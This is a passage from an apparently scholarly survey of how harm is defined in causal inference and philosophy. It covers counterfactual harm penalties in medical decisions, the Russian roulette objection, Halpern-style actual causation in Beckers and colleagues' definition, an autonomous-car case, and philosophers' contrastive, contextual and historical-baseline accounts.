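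This calculation assumes that the people in the trial and the people in the records are alike. If every man took the drug, 49% would recover. The men who choose the drug account for all of that 49%, so none of the men who decline it would have recovered on it. But 21% of men decline the drug and recover. The drug would have killed them, so the probability of counterfactual harm for men is 0.21.

The same reasoning gives a probability of harm of zero for women, because those who would have declined the drug always recover on it, and those who would have chosen it never recover without it. The trial alone would have shown only that the probability was between 0 and 0.21 for each sex.

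Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that Mueller and Pearl used the records only in the counterfactual analysis. The interventionist analysis can use them too, by treating what a patient would choose as one of his features. Among men who would decline the drug, 30% die without it and 100% die with it. Among men who would choose it, those figures are reversed. So the interventionist analysis also reveals the harm, and it shows that the men at risk are those who would decline the drug.

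They prove that whenever a trial and records can be combined, the data imply some counterfactual harm if and only if they imply that the treatment raises the death rate among either those who would choose it or those who would decline it.

The rejoinder succeeds against this example. It also suggests an obvious policy: ask each man what he would choose and do that, so that 70% of men recover. But the theorem is only about whether the data show *any* harm, and a penalty on harm requires knowing how much there is. The theorem also doesn't cover knowledge from other sources. Treatment 2 in Richens and colleagues' example raises the recovery rate, so neither analysis would detect harm from the rates alone, but someone who understood how the treatment worked would know that it kills some people who would otherwise have recovered.

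### Dawid and Senn's objections

The two approaches can give different advice when the doctor can't find out what a patient would have chosen. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, calculate how giving harm extra weight would affect recovery among the men in the example. If the doctor gives harm three times the weight of benefit ($\lambda=2$), the weighted harm is $3\times0.21=0.63$, which exceeds the benefit of 0.49, so she withholds the drug. Only 21% of the men then recover, instead of the 49% who would have recovered with the drug.

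Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Choosing the treatment with the higher recovery rate produces more recoveries than any other rule that uses the same information, so they argue that any rule that selects a different treatment leads to more deaths and is hard to defend as ethical.

A supporter of the penalty could reply that this assumes only the number of recoveries matters, which is the point in dispute. An objection from the patient's point of view is harder to answer. If he doesn't know which group he is in, the drug more than doubles his chance of recovery, so a doctor who withholds it to avoid harming him is probably doing the opposite of what he would want.

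Dawid and Senn also doubt that the calculation is often possible, because it requires the people in the trial to be like the people in the medical records. They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed in important ways from the start, and even the patients on lumiracoxib had different results. If two parts of one study can differ this much, a trial and ordinary medical records could easily differ more.

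### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, test the penalty on a case where the better option is obvious. A player must fire either a gun with six chambers or a gun with seven, each with one bullet. The six-chamber gun is the status quo. If the results of the two guns are independent, there are four possibilities:

| With six chambers | With seven chambers | Probability |
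|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 |

Switching to the seven-chamber gun has a 6/42 chance of saving the player and a 5/42 chance of killing him when he would otherwise have lived. If causing a death counts twice as much as saving a life, the harm outweighs the benefit, and following the rule means keeping the more dangerous gun.

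The harm-penalised utility gives the same advice at a much lower weight. With the six-chamber gun as the default, the gain from switching is

$$\frac{6}{42}-(1+\lambda)\frac{5}{42}=\frac{1-5\lambda}{42},$$

which is negative whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.2. Counting a death caused twice corresponds to $\lambda=1$.

This result depends on the default. If the default is not playing, each gun harms exactly the players it kills, and the seven-chamber gun is better for every $\lambda$. A default of no treatment therefore avoids the problem here. The problem remains if the default is the current treatment, which is a natural choice for a hospital deciding whether to replace its standard care.

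Gelman and Mikhaeil instead propose calculating the player's chance of survival with each gun before applying the unequal weights. Switching guns raises his chance from 5/6 to 6/7, which is only a gain, so under the rule he should switch.

Gelman and Mikhaeil would not do this in every case with the same numbers. Suppose one snakebite antidote fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. Switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, and they think someone could reasonably give those deaths extra weight. In Russian roulette there are no such people, because the spin of the cylinder decides who dies.

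The distinction makes sense, but it is unclear why it should matter to a patient who doesn't know which conditions he has. His chance of survival is 5/6 with the old antidote and 6/7 with the new one, the same as in roulette.

### Replies from Koch and colleagues

Koch and colleagues answer that a utility function represents someone's preferences in a particular setting, so one that is absurd for roulette may be reasonable elsewhere. In an earlier version of their paper, they gave the example of a physician who prefers standard care because she cares more about avoiding the deaths that a change would cause than about the expected gain.

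The August 2026 version replaces the physician with a judge, who can release a defendant or set cash bail. One in six defendants would be rearrested before trial if released, and one in seven if given bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes one for about 12%. A judge who is especially worried about the harm done by state coercion might release the defendants.

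That seems reasonable, but the counterfactual may not be the reason. Bail is a burden on everyone who has to pay it or wait in jail, and an ordinary utility function can subtract a fixed amount for that. The preference is harder to defend in the physician's case, which is a better test. If the two treatments differ only in how many patients survive, a patient who wants to live has no reason to prefer the standard one.

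Koch and colleagues' objection to Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is stronger. The original utility function has values only for living and dying, so someone has to extend it to chances of survival, and there are many ways to do that. Let $p_0$ be the chance of survival with the old gun and $p_1$ the chance with the new one. The formula

$$0.5(1-p_0)p_1-p_0(1-p_1)$$

agrees with Gelman and Mikhaeil's whenever survival or death is certain. For the two guns it gives $-1/21$, which again favours the more dangerous one. "Do no harm" doesn't tell anyone which extension to use.

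Another of their results creates a difficulty for the harm penalty. Koch and Imai had shown in 2025 which counterfactual utilities have averages that trials can always determine. When there are only two treatments, every such utility ranks them the same way as some ordinary utility. So if a harm penalty leads to recommendations that no ordinary utility would give, calculating it requires information that a trial may not provide.

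Another problem arises with more than two treatments. In an example from Koch and colleagues, treatment A gives a health score of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B gives 1, 6 or 8, and C gives 3, 5 or 7. If the results are independent, a patient would do better on A than on B, better on B than on C, and better on C than on A, each with probability 5/9. A rule that prefers whichever treatment would more often have been better therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud used a rule of this kind in 2026 to argue that counterfactual preferences can be inconsistent.

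Koch and colleagues reply that each comparison belongs to a different decision problem, and that evaluating all the treatments together removes the circle. But the ranking of A and B can then depend on what C is like. A fixed default also prevents circles, because it gives each treatment a single score.

### Where "first, do no harm" comes from

Mikhaeil returned to the example of the physician in a May 2026 blog post, *The Application Matters*. He accepts that intuitions about roulette may not carry over to medicine, but asks whether the maxim was ever meant as a rule about outcomes.

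Mikhaeil cites a 2005 paper by Cedric Smith that traces "First, do no harm" to Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician. The phrase is not in the Hippocratic Oath. The American physician Louis Lasagna objected that following it literally would deny everyone important treatment, since only useless remedies are sure to do no harm.

The Hippocratic text *Epidemics I* has a similar line, which tells physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads it as part of an ethic about the physician's character and her duties to the patient in front of her. Following the ethicist Lynn Jansen, he interprets the second half as a limit on what a physician may do as a professional. She tries to benefit the patient's life as a whole, but refuses to do so by damaging his health. Read this way, the line doesn't specify how many lives saved would make up for one death caused.

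Given this history, supporters of the penalty can't claim that doctors have been committed to it since antiquity. The penalty could still be a good rule without that tradition. Mikhaeil also argues, more practically, that modern medical ethics expects patients to help weigh risks against benefits. If so, no statistician or hospital should choose one value of $\lambda$ for everybody.

### Beckers's compromise on counterfactual probabilities

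The dispute is partly over whether there is any fact about what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. In 2000, Dawid attacked the use of counterfactuals in statistics, and Pearl replied in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000) that the field had seen many "well-meaning crusades" against metaphysics. Pearl assumes that hidden factors determine how each patient would respond to each treatment, even if nobody can discover them. Dawid thinks such factors often don't exist, and that without them it is meaningless to ask what would have happened.

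In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid that a model should include only real factors. He proves that adding real factors can't always remove the chance from a model, even if the world is deterministic at the finest level of detail. But he agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals have probabilities, and gives a way to calculate them.

The method applies to a model that includes every real cause of the outcome. If the outcome still depends partly on chance, Beckers treats the outcomes under different treatments as independent, because any connection between them would have to come from a cause already in the model. Suppose a patient took a drug and recovered, and patients exactly like him recover without it with probability $q$. The probability that he would not have recovered without it is then $1-q$. On Pearl's approach, the same data usually allow a range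 of answers, in some cases from 0 to 1.

This gives Dawid a model with no invented factors and Pearl an exact answer. In the roulette example, if the spin is truly random, the probability of harm is exactly 5/42. The penalty still favors the more dangerous gun, because agreeing on the probability of harm doesn't settle how much weight harm should have.

The method can also give badly wrong results if the model leaves out a cause. In Mueller and Pearl's example, someone who didn't know what the patients would have chosen might treat the two outcomes as independent and calculate the probability of harm as $0.21\times0.51$, or about 0.11, for both sexes. The correct figures are 0.21 for men and 0 for women. Doctors rarely know every cause of a patient's recovery. Beckers expects the method to be most useful for systems that people have built, such as manufacturing processes and computer programs,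 including AI systems.

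## Harm as causing an outcome worse than a default

The measures of harm in the dispute over treatments all depend on whether a patient would have done better with a different treatment or none. Beckers and colleagues think this comparison misses some harms because it misses some causes, such as Batman's heart attack. Their paper *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022, with a longer version in 2024) defines harm using a definition of causation that covers such cases.

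### Actual causation

The usual test for causation is the but-for test: one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The heart attack fails this test because of the cannonball. Starting in 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published several definitions of actual causation that relax the test. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes these as still the most influential account, although other researchers keep finding counterexamples and proposing alternatives.

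Beckers and colleagues use a version that Halpern published in 2015, and they make it contrastive, meaning that it compares what happened with a particular alternative. Suppose that a variable $X$ had the value $x$ and the outcome $O$ was $o$. Then $X=x$ rather than $X=x'$ caused $O=o$ rather than $O=o'$ if three conditions hold:

1. $X=x$ and $O=o$ both really happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, $W$, such that changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at its actual values makes the outcome $o'$.
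3. No part of $X=x$ would have been enough by itself. This matters only when the cause consists of several events together.

If $W$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. Holding variables at their actual values has the same effect as blocking a causal path in Richens and colleagues' path-specific harm. But here nobody has to choose the variables, because the condition is met if *any* set works.

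### The conditions for harm

To get from causation to harm, Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a utility $u$ for the person affected. They also set a default utility $d$, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. The event $X=x$ harms the person if:

- the outcome is worse than the default: $u(o)<d$; and
- for some alternative $x'$ and some better outcome $o'$, $X=x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

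The event *strictly* harms her if, in addition, the same alternative $x'$ would have led to an outcome no worse than the actual one when nothing is held fixed. If $o''$ is that outcome, the condition is $u(o)\le u(o'')$.

The default utility need not result from any particular action. A doctor who prescribes the standard medication can therefore harm a patient who turns out to be allergic to it. Beckers and colleagues used this case to argue against defining harm relative to a default action.

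### The heart attack

In the model of Batman's death, $H$ is 1 if he has a heart attack and $C$ is 1 if the cannonball hits his body. $S$ is 1 if he dies of the heart attack, $K$ is 1 if the cannonball kills him, and $D$ is 1 if he dies at all. The equations are

$$S=H,\qquad K=C\wedge\neg S,\qquad D=S\vee K$$

In words, the cannonball kills him only if it hits him and the heart attack has not already killed him, and he dies if either of them kills him. The cannonball hits him in every row of this table:

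| | $H$ | $S$ | $K$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, with $K$ held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the counterfactual comparative account, the heart attack did not harm Batman, because the account compares only the first two rows and he dies in both. Halpern's definition also allows a comparison with the last row, where he lives. Under that definition, the heart attack caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

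In the last row, a cannonball hits a living man and does not kill him, which could not have happened in the story. The definition allows unrealistic comparisons like this one, which gives the right answer for Batman but causes trouble in some other cases.

The definition also handles the case of Bobby Knight, who chokes Phil but would otherwise have dismembered him. The choking counts as a harm as long as the model includes the option of leaving Phil alone and the default is that Phil is unhurt, because any alternative in the model can serve as $x'$. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both.

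### Golf clubs and tips

When Batman keeps the golf clubs, he causes Robin not to have them, so the causal condition holds. But Beckers and colleagues set the default at the utility of having no clubs. Robin is not below that level, so on their account Batman does not harm him. Now suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for many years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. The default is then plausibly that Robin gets clubs, so Batman harms him by keeping them.

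Tipping works the same way. American waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so the natural default is a tip, and a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, and leaving nothing does no harm. The equations and utilities can be identical in both places, so whether the customer harms the waiter depends only on the default utility.

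A case from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg shows why Beckers and colleagues include the alternative $x'$ in their definition instead of counting any cause of an outcome below the default as harm. Barney has a painful disease. Pill A alone partially cures it, pills A and B together cure it completely, and nothing helps without pill A. Misinformed about this, he takes only pill A. Taking it causes the partial cure, which leaves him below the default of full health, so the simpler definition would imply that pill A harmed him. Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that it didn't, because he would have been worse off without it. Their definition does imply that he harmed himself by not taking pill B, which seems right.

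### The car and the fence

An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on the highway. It will hit that car within 8 seconds, but its designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control. The system steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him more severely.

The manufacturer built the system so that in such situations it could only drive into the fence ($F=1$) or do nothing ($F=0$). Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. He did not in fact hit the other car, and if we hold that fixed and change $F$ to 0, he is unhurt. Hitting the fence therefore caused his injury, and if the default is being unhurt, the system harmed him.

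But it did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would really have led to the worse collision. The manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

Bob thinks he could have avoided both crashes if the system had alerted him, by swerving into the oncoming lane and back. His model has a third option, $F=2$, in which the system alerts him. If he is right about his driving, the alert would have left him unhurt, with no need to hold any variables fixed, so the system strictly harmed him.

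Beckers and colleagues want the definition to show exactly what the two sides disagree about, and they deliberately leave open who is right. The sides disagree about whether alerting Bob was an option and what would have happened if the system had alerted him.

The example also suggests a loophole. The manufacturer's model accurately describes the car it built, and the car is cleared of strict harm partly because it has so few options. A regulator using this definition would have to apply it to the decision to leave out the alert as well as to the car's choice on the road.

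### Earlier contrastive definitions

The philosopher Thomas Bontly had already proposed a contrastive account of harm in 2016. On his account, an event harms a person if and only if it, rather than some contrasting event, causes one state of affairs rather than another, and she is worse off in the first state than she would be in the second. Beckers and colleagues say that their causal condition is a formal version of this.

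Northcott had published a very similar definition in 2015. He holds that harm is always relative to a pair of contrasts, which the context usually supplies, and that there is no further fact about whether an event was harmful. For example, sipping hemlock rather than wine harmed Socrates, but sipping hemlock rather than guzzling it did not.

Northcott interprets "rather than" with the but-for test, so his account doesn't solve preemption. Beckers and colleagues added a formal definition of causation that does, along with a default utility and a distinction between harm and strict harm. They also let any alternative in the model serve as the contrast, instead of leaving that choice to context.

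Northcott doubted that preemption needed a uniform solution, because people's judgments about it are inconsistent. In one of his cases, a hotel guest returns an unused coupon for a free drink. The receptionist gives it to a new guest, and the drink makes him ill. If the first guest had kept the coupon, the receptionist would have given the new guest another one. People typically say that returning the coupon did not harm the new guest. In another case, a loan shark breaks a man's legs just before hired thugs would have done it, and people typically say that the loan shark harmed the man.

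Both cases have the same structure as the heart attack case. If the coupon had not been returned, and we hold fixed that the receptionist did not hand out another, the new guest would have had no drink and stayed well. With good health as the default, the new definition therefore implies that returning the coupon harmed the guest. This is wrong, though the definition handles the loan shark case correctly. Changing the default does not help, because falling ill from a drink is surely worse than any reasonable default.

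Northcott's account handles neglected plants better than a default utility does. A man's friend promises to water his plants but forgets, and they die. The Queen of England didn't water them either, but on Northcott's account only the friend harmed the man, because social norms make the friend's watering the relevant contrast. A default utility can't distinguish the two failures, because it applies to the outcome, which is the same for both. If the model includes the Queen's choice as a variable, her failure to water the plants meets both conditions for harm, so the modeller has to leave her out.

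### Degrees of harm

In *Quantifying Harm* (2023), which they have since expanded, Beckers and colleagues measure how much harm an event did. For each alternative $x'$ and each outcome $o'$ that satisfy the definition of causation, they calculate

$$\max\{0,\;\min\{d,u(o')\}-u(o)\}$$

The harm is the largest of these numbers, which is how far the person falls below the default, or below the best available comparison if that comparison is worse than the default.

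Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. If Alice can tip at most $5, tipping $5 does no harm, because she could not have given more. If she tips only $1, the harm is $0.05-0.01=0.04$. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, but she would have to leave all $30 to maximise the waiter's utility.

Beckers and colleagues take recovery as the default and compare each option with all the others. For the two treatments with an 80% recovery rate, this method gives higher figures than Richens and colleagues' 0 for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2, who make up $0.2\times0.8=16\%$ of the total. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills, including those the disease would have killed without treatment.

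Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 either cures patients or does nothing, so it is odd to say that it harms 16% of them. Doctors would normally say that it is less beneficial than treatment 2 for those patients. This is a fair point about the word "harm", but the comparison with every option has the advantage that a doctor can't minimise this kind of harm by treating nobody. On the same assumptions, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46% of patients, because 92% of those who die untreated would have survived on at least one of the treatments.

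### Uncertainty and groups

When the outcome is uncertain, the obvious approach is to average the harm over the possible outcomes. Suppose a patient can take medication that keeps him stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that cures him but has a small chance $p$ of killing him. If the default is full health, surgery has the lower expected harm. If he has become used to his condition and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of $0.5p$. Beckers and colleagues present this as a way to express the idea that one shouldn't gamble when a good enough result is guaranteed. But the medication then has the lower expected harm however small $p$ is, so even a one-in-a-billion risk of death would rule out the surgery.

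Beckers and colleagues think that averaging can also give the wrong answer because people do not take small probabilities at face value. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident on each trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. Most people still prefer to drive at the limit. If death has a very large disutility, minimising expected harm favours the slower speed. To match people's preference, they replace each probability with a weight and give fatal accidents a weight of zero.

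This describes how drivers think, but it is a strange rule for a driverless-car company. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would kill about 1,000 people and the slower ones about 500, but the difference would not show once the weights were applied. Beckers and colleagues accept that policy-makers must consider both what people's weights are and what the weights should be.

Beckers and colleagues apply the same idea to a puzzle from Norcross, who argues that people rank three events in a circle. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches. The headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people accept the risk of driving to a pharmacy for a painkiller. But that risk seems worse than one death if it comes from a poisonous gas released over a city. Beckers and colleagues reply that people ignore the familiar risk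 of driving and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so the circle involves two different risks.

Adding up harms also ignores who suffers them. A policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems worse if they all belong to one poor minority than if they are a random selection. Beckers and colleagues therefore list groups in advance and add a fixed penalty whenever the average harm to one of them exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount.

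Beckers and colleagues are less successful with a famous case about organ donation, in which a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. They set the default for all six as continuing in their current state of health, and conclude that killing Billy harms him while leaving him alone harms nobody. But the five patients will die without the organs, which is worse than that default, and the hospital could have prevented it. So leaving Billy alone harms all five under the definition. Beckers and colleagues' conclusion follows only if the default for the patients is to die of their illnesses.

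### Does the default utility do the moral work?

The organ case illustrates the most obvious objection to the definition, which is that wherever people disagree about harm, someone can choose a default that supports either side. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default, and they call this flexibility a feature. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life can interpret their dispute as one about the right default.

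That is a reasonable description of the dispute, but it doesn't help resolve it. It also creates a problem for Beckers and colleagues, who insist that harm is morally neutral because forest fires can cause harm just as people can. They justify the default in the golf-club case by noting that nothing suggests Robin is "entitled to expect golf clubs". Entitlement is a moral idea, and moral ideas are also at least part of why an American customer's failure to tip counts as a harm. The definition of harm may be neutral once the default is chosen, but people will often use moral judgments to choose it.

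Their complaint that a default action leaves too much freedom therefore also applies to a default utility, though a default utility may be easier to choose in advance. "Alive and uninjured" is a sensible default for nearly everyone on a road, but a car's default action depends on the traffic around it.

### Does the choice of variables decide the verdict?

A modeller can also change the verdict by changing the variables, as Bob and the manufacturer do. In an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast-moving river and accidentally breaks her arm. If the only possibilities in the model are the rescue that happened and no rescue, Veronica did not harm Betty. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, and the default is that Betty is safe and uninjured, then Veronica did harm her.

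Beckers and colleagues agree that there is often no single correct model, but they reply that a debate about harm "cannot even be had" unless people are explicit about the causal structure. This is an exaggeration, since Bob could explain his complaint to a judge without any equations. But a model does make assumptions harder to hide. Anyone who reads the manufacturer's model can see that it has no option for alerting the driver.

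Explicit models don't remove every disagreement, because two cases can have the same model and still seem different. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, an officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone, but one soldier is a spy who will do the opposite of what he is told. Whatever the officer decides, one soldier shoots and the victim dies. The definition implies that the officer caused the death either way, which seems right only if he gave the order. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem about causation in general and set it aside.

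### Richens and colleagues' counterexamples

Richens and colleagues think the problem is too serious to set aside. In a more elaborate version, a soldier is drowning and his officer can swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue attempt would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, and even strictly harmed him, although the officer could not have saved him.

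The same kind of impossible comparison gave the right answer for Batman. Allowing it for the heart attack but not for the officer would require a rule about which variables to hold fixed, and the definition was meant to work without such a rule.

In another case, Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Richens and colleagues think that Alice merely failed to benefit Bob. The definition implies that she harmed him, because being robbed is worse than the default and her gift would have prevented it. Beckers and colleagues accept this, saying that causing someone to be robbed is very different from causing him to have no golf clubs, and that Alice can cause harm without being to blame for it.

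The same reply is weaker in a third case. Alice steals money from Bob's account and Eve replaces it. Bob ends up with what he had at the start, which is not below the default, so the definition implies that the theft did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues say that calling it harmful confuses harm with wrongdoing. But Bob was poorer until Eve replaced the money, whether or not anyone was to blame. Northcott offers a better answer. He discusses a man who loses his legs in an accident and then gets superior bionic ones, and says that the accident can be harmful in the short run and beneficial in the long run. Bob's outcome is likewise below the default if it is measured just after the theft.

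Richens and colleagues also object that the definition is hard to compute. To show that an event was not a cause, a program may have to try every set of variables it could hold fixed, and with 30 variables there are more than a billion such sets. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether there was harm is DP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The time required probably grows exponentially with the number of variables.

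They don't expect this to matter much, because most models of harm will have few variables, and the but-for test is often enough and much faster. That may be true of a court case about one accident, but it is less likely to be true of a machine that has to estimate the harm of a long sequence of actions before taking them, which is the use Richens and colleagues have in mind. Their measure is easier to calculate because it makes a single comparison.

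### Inferring a system's beliefs about harm

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* uses both approaches to examine how much an observer can learn about the harm an AI system *expects* to do. The paper assumes that the system correctly predicts the results of its decisions in a familiar environment. The observer can see those results but not the system's causal model.

The main text uses a measure like that of Richens and colleagues. Suppose a decision leads to a good outcome with probability $p$, and the default decision does so with probability $p_0$. The expected harm is the probability that the default would have succeeded where the decision fails, and it must lie between

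$$\max\{0,\;p_0-p\}\quad\text{and}\quad\min\{p_0,\;1-p\}$$

The theorem as printed has $p$ where the definition of harm requires $1-p$. The printed version implies that a decision that always succeeds is certain to do harm if the default always succeeds too.

If the decision succeeds 80% of the time and the default 90%, the system must expect to harm between 10% and 20% of people. If the default succeeds 50% of the time, the range is 0 to 20%, and the observer can't rule out that the system expects to do no harm. An appendix adds a "causal harm gap" based on Beckers and colleagues' definition. The paper reports that the system's behaviour places similar limits on what it can believe about harm under some of the alternatives to the counterfactual measure.

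## Philosophical accounts of harm since the causal definitions appeared

Both groups of AI researchers discuss philosophers' work on harm. Richens and colleagues compare their measure with Elizabeth Harman's view that causing someone pain, disease, disability or death harms them, whatever would have happened otherwise. They point out that causal accounts like hers treat some states as bad in themselves but don't explain how to tell whether an action caused such a state.

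Two later philosophical papers on the same problems, Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* and Unruh's *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (2024), do not mention the AI definitions or cite either group of AI researchers. Thieme's paper offers a new solution to preemption and cites 35 works, some from 2024, but it doesn't cite Bontly's or Northcott's contrastive accounts either. Unruh's paper is a short reply to critics with only six references. Johansson and Risberg had no chance to cite the AI researchers in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, whose newest dated reference is from 2021.

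Two papers are too few to show that the field has ignored the definitions. But Yan Kai Zhou's survey *What Harm Means* (2026) still finds significant disagreement about what counts as harm, so the definitions have not settled the question. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare an event with. The AI researchers left that to whoever chooses the default action or the default utility, so a philosopher with a good rule for choosing the comparison could help them.

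### Thieme's relevant alternatives

Thieme's rule starts from a case in which Arya has a painful disease and must take exactly one of three drugs. The red drug would cure her. Blue drug B would ease her symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living, and blue drug C would leave her even worse off. She doesn't know what the drugs do, but she likes blue, so she takes B and would otherwise have taken C. The counterfactual comparative account therefore implies that taking B benefited her, although she had every reason to take the red drug instead.

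Thieme blames the way the account groups her options. If we ask about "taking a blue drug" instead of "taking B", the alternative is the red drug, and her choice counts as a harm. He proposes this way of finding the right grouping:

1. List the lives that the agent's available acts could give the person affected.
2. Divide them at some level of lifetime welfare, so that every life above the line is more like the best one than the worst, and every life below it is more like the worst. Likeness here means how well the person fares, both overall and over time.
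3. Group the acts in the same way. An act harms the person overall if it belongs to the worse group, and benefits her overall if it belongs to the better one.

Drug B falls in the worse group with C, so taking it harms Arya. The rule also works when Jill punches a film star called Jack and ruins his career, but would have shot him if she hadn't punched him. She could also have left him alone. Thieme judges that Jack's life after the punch is more like being shot than like being left alone, so the punch harms him.

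Thieme's dividing line resembles a default utility, but it comes from the available options, so nobody has to choose it. He admits that "more like" is vague. A more serious problem is that adding terrible options can turn a harm into a benefit. In another of his examples, an investor could do very well by keeping her holdings. She instead makes an investment that loses a little money, when two others would have ruined her. Thieme concludes that her choice benefits her overall, because the result is more like the best outcome than the worst. Without the two ruinous options, the same choice would have been the worst available and would have harmed her.

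By this reasoning, a pickpocket who could have shot his victim benefits the victim by only taking his wallet. Thieme could avoid this result by leaving the shooting off the list of options, but then someone has to decide which options belong on it, as with the autonomous car that could not alert its driver.

The rule also counts it as a harm when Batman keeps the golf clubs. If he can only keep them or give them away, keeping them is the worse option, and the rule always puts the best and worst outcomes in different groups. Setting the default utility to that of having no clubs avoids this result.

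Cases where one person preempts another are also difficult. If Alice robs Bob of his clubs when Eve would otherwise have done so, and Alice couldn't have protected him from Eve, Bob loses his clubs whatever Alice does. Thieme's account implies that Alice did not harm Bob, because it treats an act as neutral if all the agent's options leave the person equally well off. The definition by Beckers and colleagues correctly implies that she did harm him, because it holds fixed that Eve did not rob him. But their definition gives the wrong answer about the officer who could not have saved the drowning soldier from the sharpshooters, a case that Thieme's account gets right.

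### A comparison set by the conversation

Richens and colleagues said that the context of a question usually implies the default action. Norcross's philosophical theory of harm also relies on context. He holds that saying an act harmed someone means that it left her worse off than the "appropriate alternative" would have, and that the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate.

In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) defends the view with an example about a panel of 100 buttons. Suppose they are numbered from 0 to 99, and each causes a victim pain at the level of its number. If nobody presses a button, the victim suffers at level 100. The agent presses button 99. If each level of pain lowers utility by 1, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of 0 when the default is pressing nothing and 99 when the default is pressing button 0. Norcross thinks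 almost any conversation about the case would make pressing button 0 the appropriate alternative, because it was just as easy to press.

In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Ben Eggleston prefers a comparison that stays the same in every conversation. He defends two versions, one in which the agent is inactive and one in which the agent is absent. Both imply that pressing button 99 benefits the victim slightly. Eggleston accepts this but adds that it doesn't excuse the agent, who should have pressed a different button.

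Norcross replies that the two versions can disagree. Suppose a bystander would have pressed button 0 if the agent had not been there. Pressing 99 is then a serious harm compared with the agent's absence, but still a benefit compared with the agent standing idle. A designer who wanted "doing nothing" as the default would also have to choose between absence and idleness. A program that is running but gives no advice about a scan may leave the patient undiagnosed, whereas a hospital without the program might have had a doctor look at the scan.

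Daniel Immerman's account also uses a fixed comparison, a "worse than nothing" baseline. Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the account fails when an agent performs several actions at once, as many automated systems do.

Eggleston objects that contextualism lets someone say, "Yesterday I truthfully called that act a harming, but it was not a harming." Norcross answers that people can say similar things about "here" and "polite", whose meaning depends on where the speaker is or who they are with. Johansson and Risberg offer better evidence against him. Whether a man counts as tall depends on whether he is compared with his colleagues or with basketball players, but a mosquito bite still counts as harmful in a conversation about deaths. They also ask how a moral rule against harming could apply if harm depended on context, since a person either performs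 an act or doesn't.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong pressed Norcross to explain more fully how context determines the appropriate alternative. Without that explanation, contextualism is no more useful to a designer than Richens and colleagues' own appeal to context.

Norcross concludes that harm should have no basic role in moral thinking. He argues that once we know what every button does, we learn nothing more about how bad it was to press 99 by finding out whether it was a "harm". If he is right, there is no reason to add a harm penalty to an objective that already takes full account of everyone's welfare. A consequentialist like Norcross can accept that conclusion, but someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will not.

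### A comparison with the past

*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) proposes that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. This comparison does not depend on conversation or custom.

In Beckers and colleagues' terms, Zhou's baseline sets the default utility at the person's level just before the event. They did something similar in the organ donation case, where each patient's default was his current state of health. Zhou takes no position on what causation is, except to assume that simple but-for theories are false, and relies on common sense about particular cases. Halpern's definition of causation could fill that gap, and Zhou's baseline would give Beckers and colleagues a general rule for setting defaults, which they lack.

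The combination would change some of their verdicts. For example, a customer who leaves an American waiter no tip would not harm him, because the waiter is no worse off than before the customer arrived.

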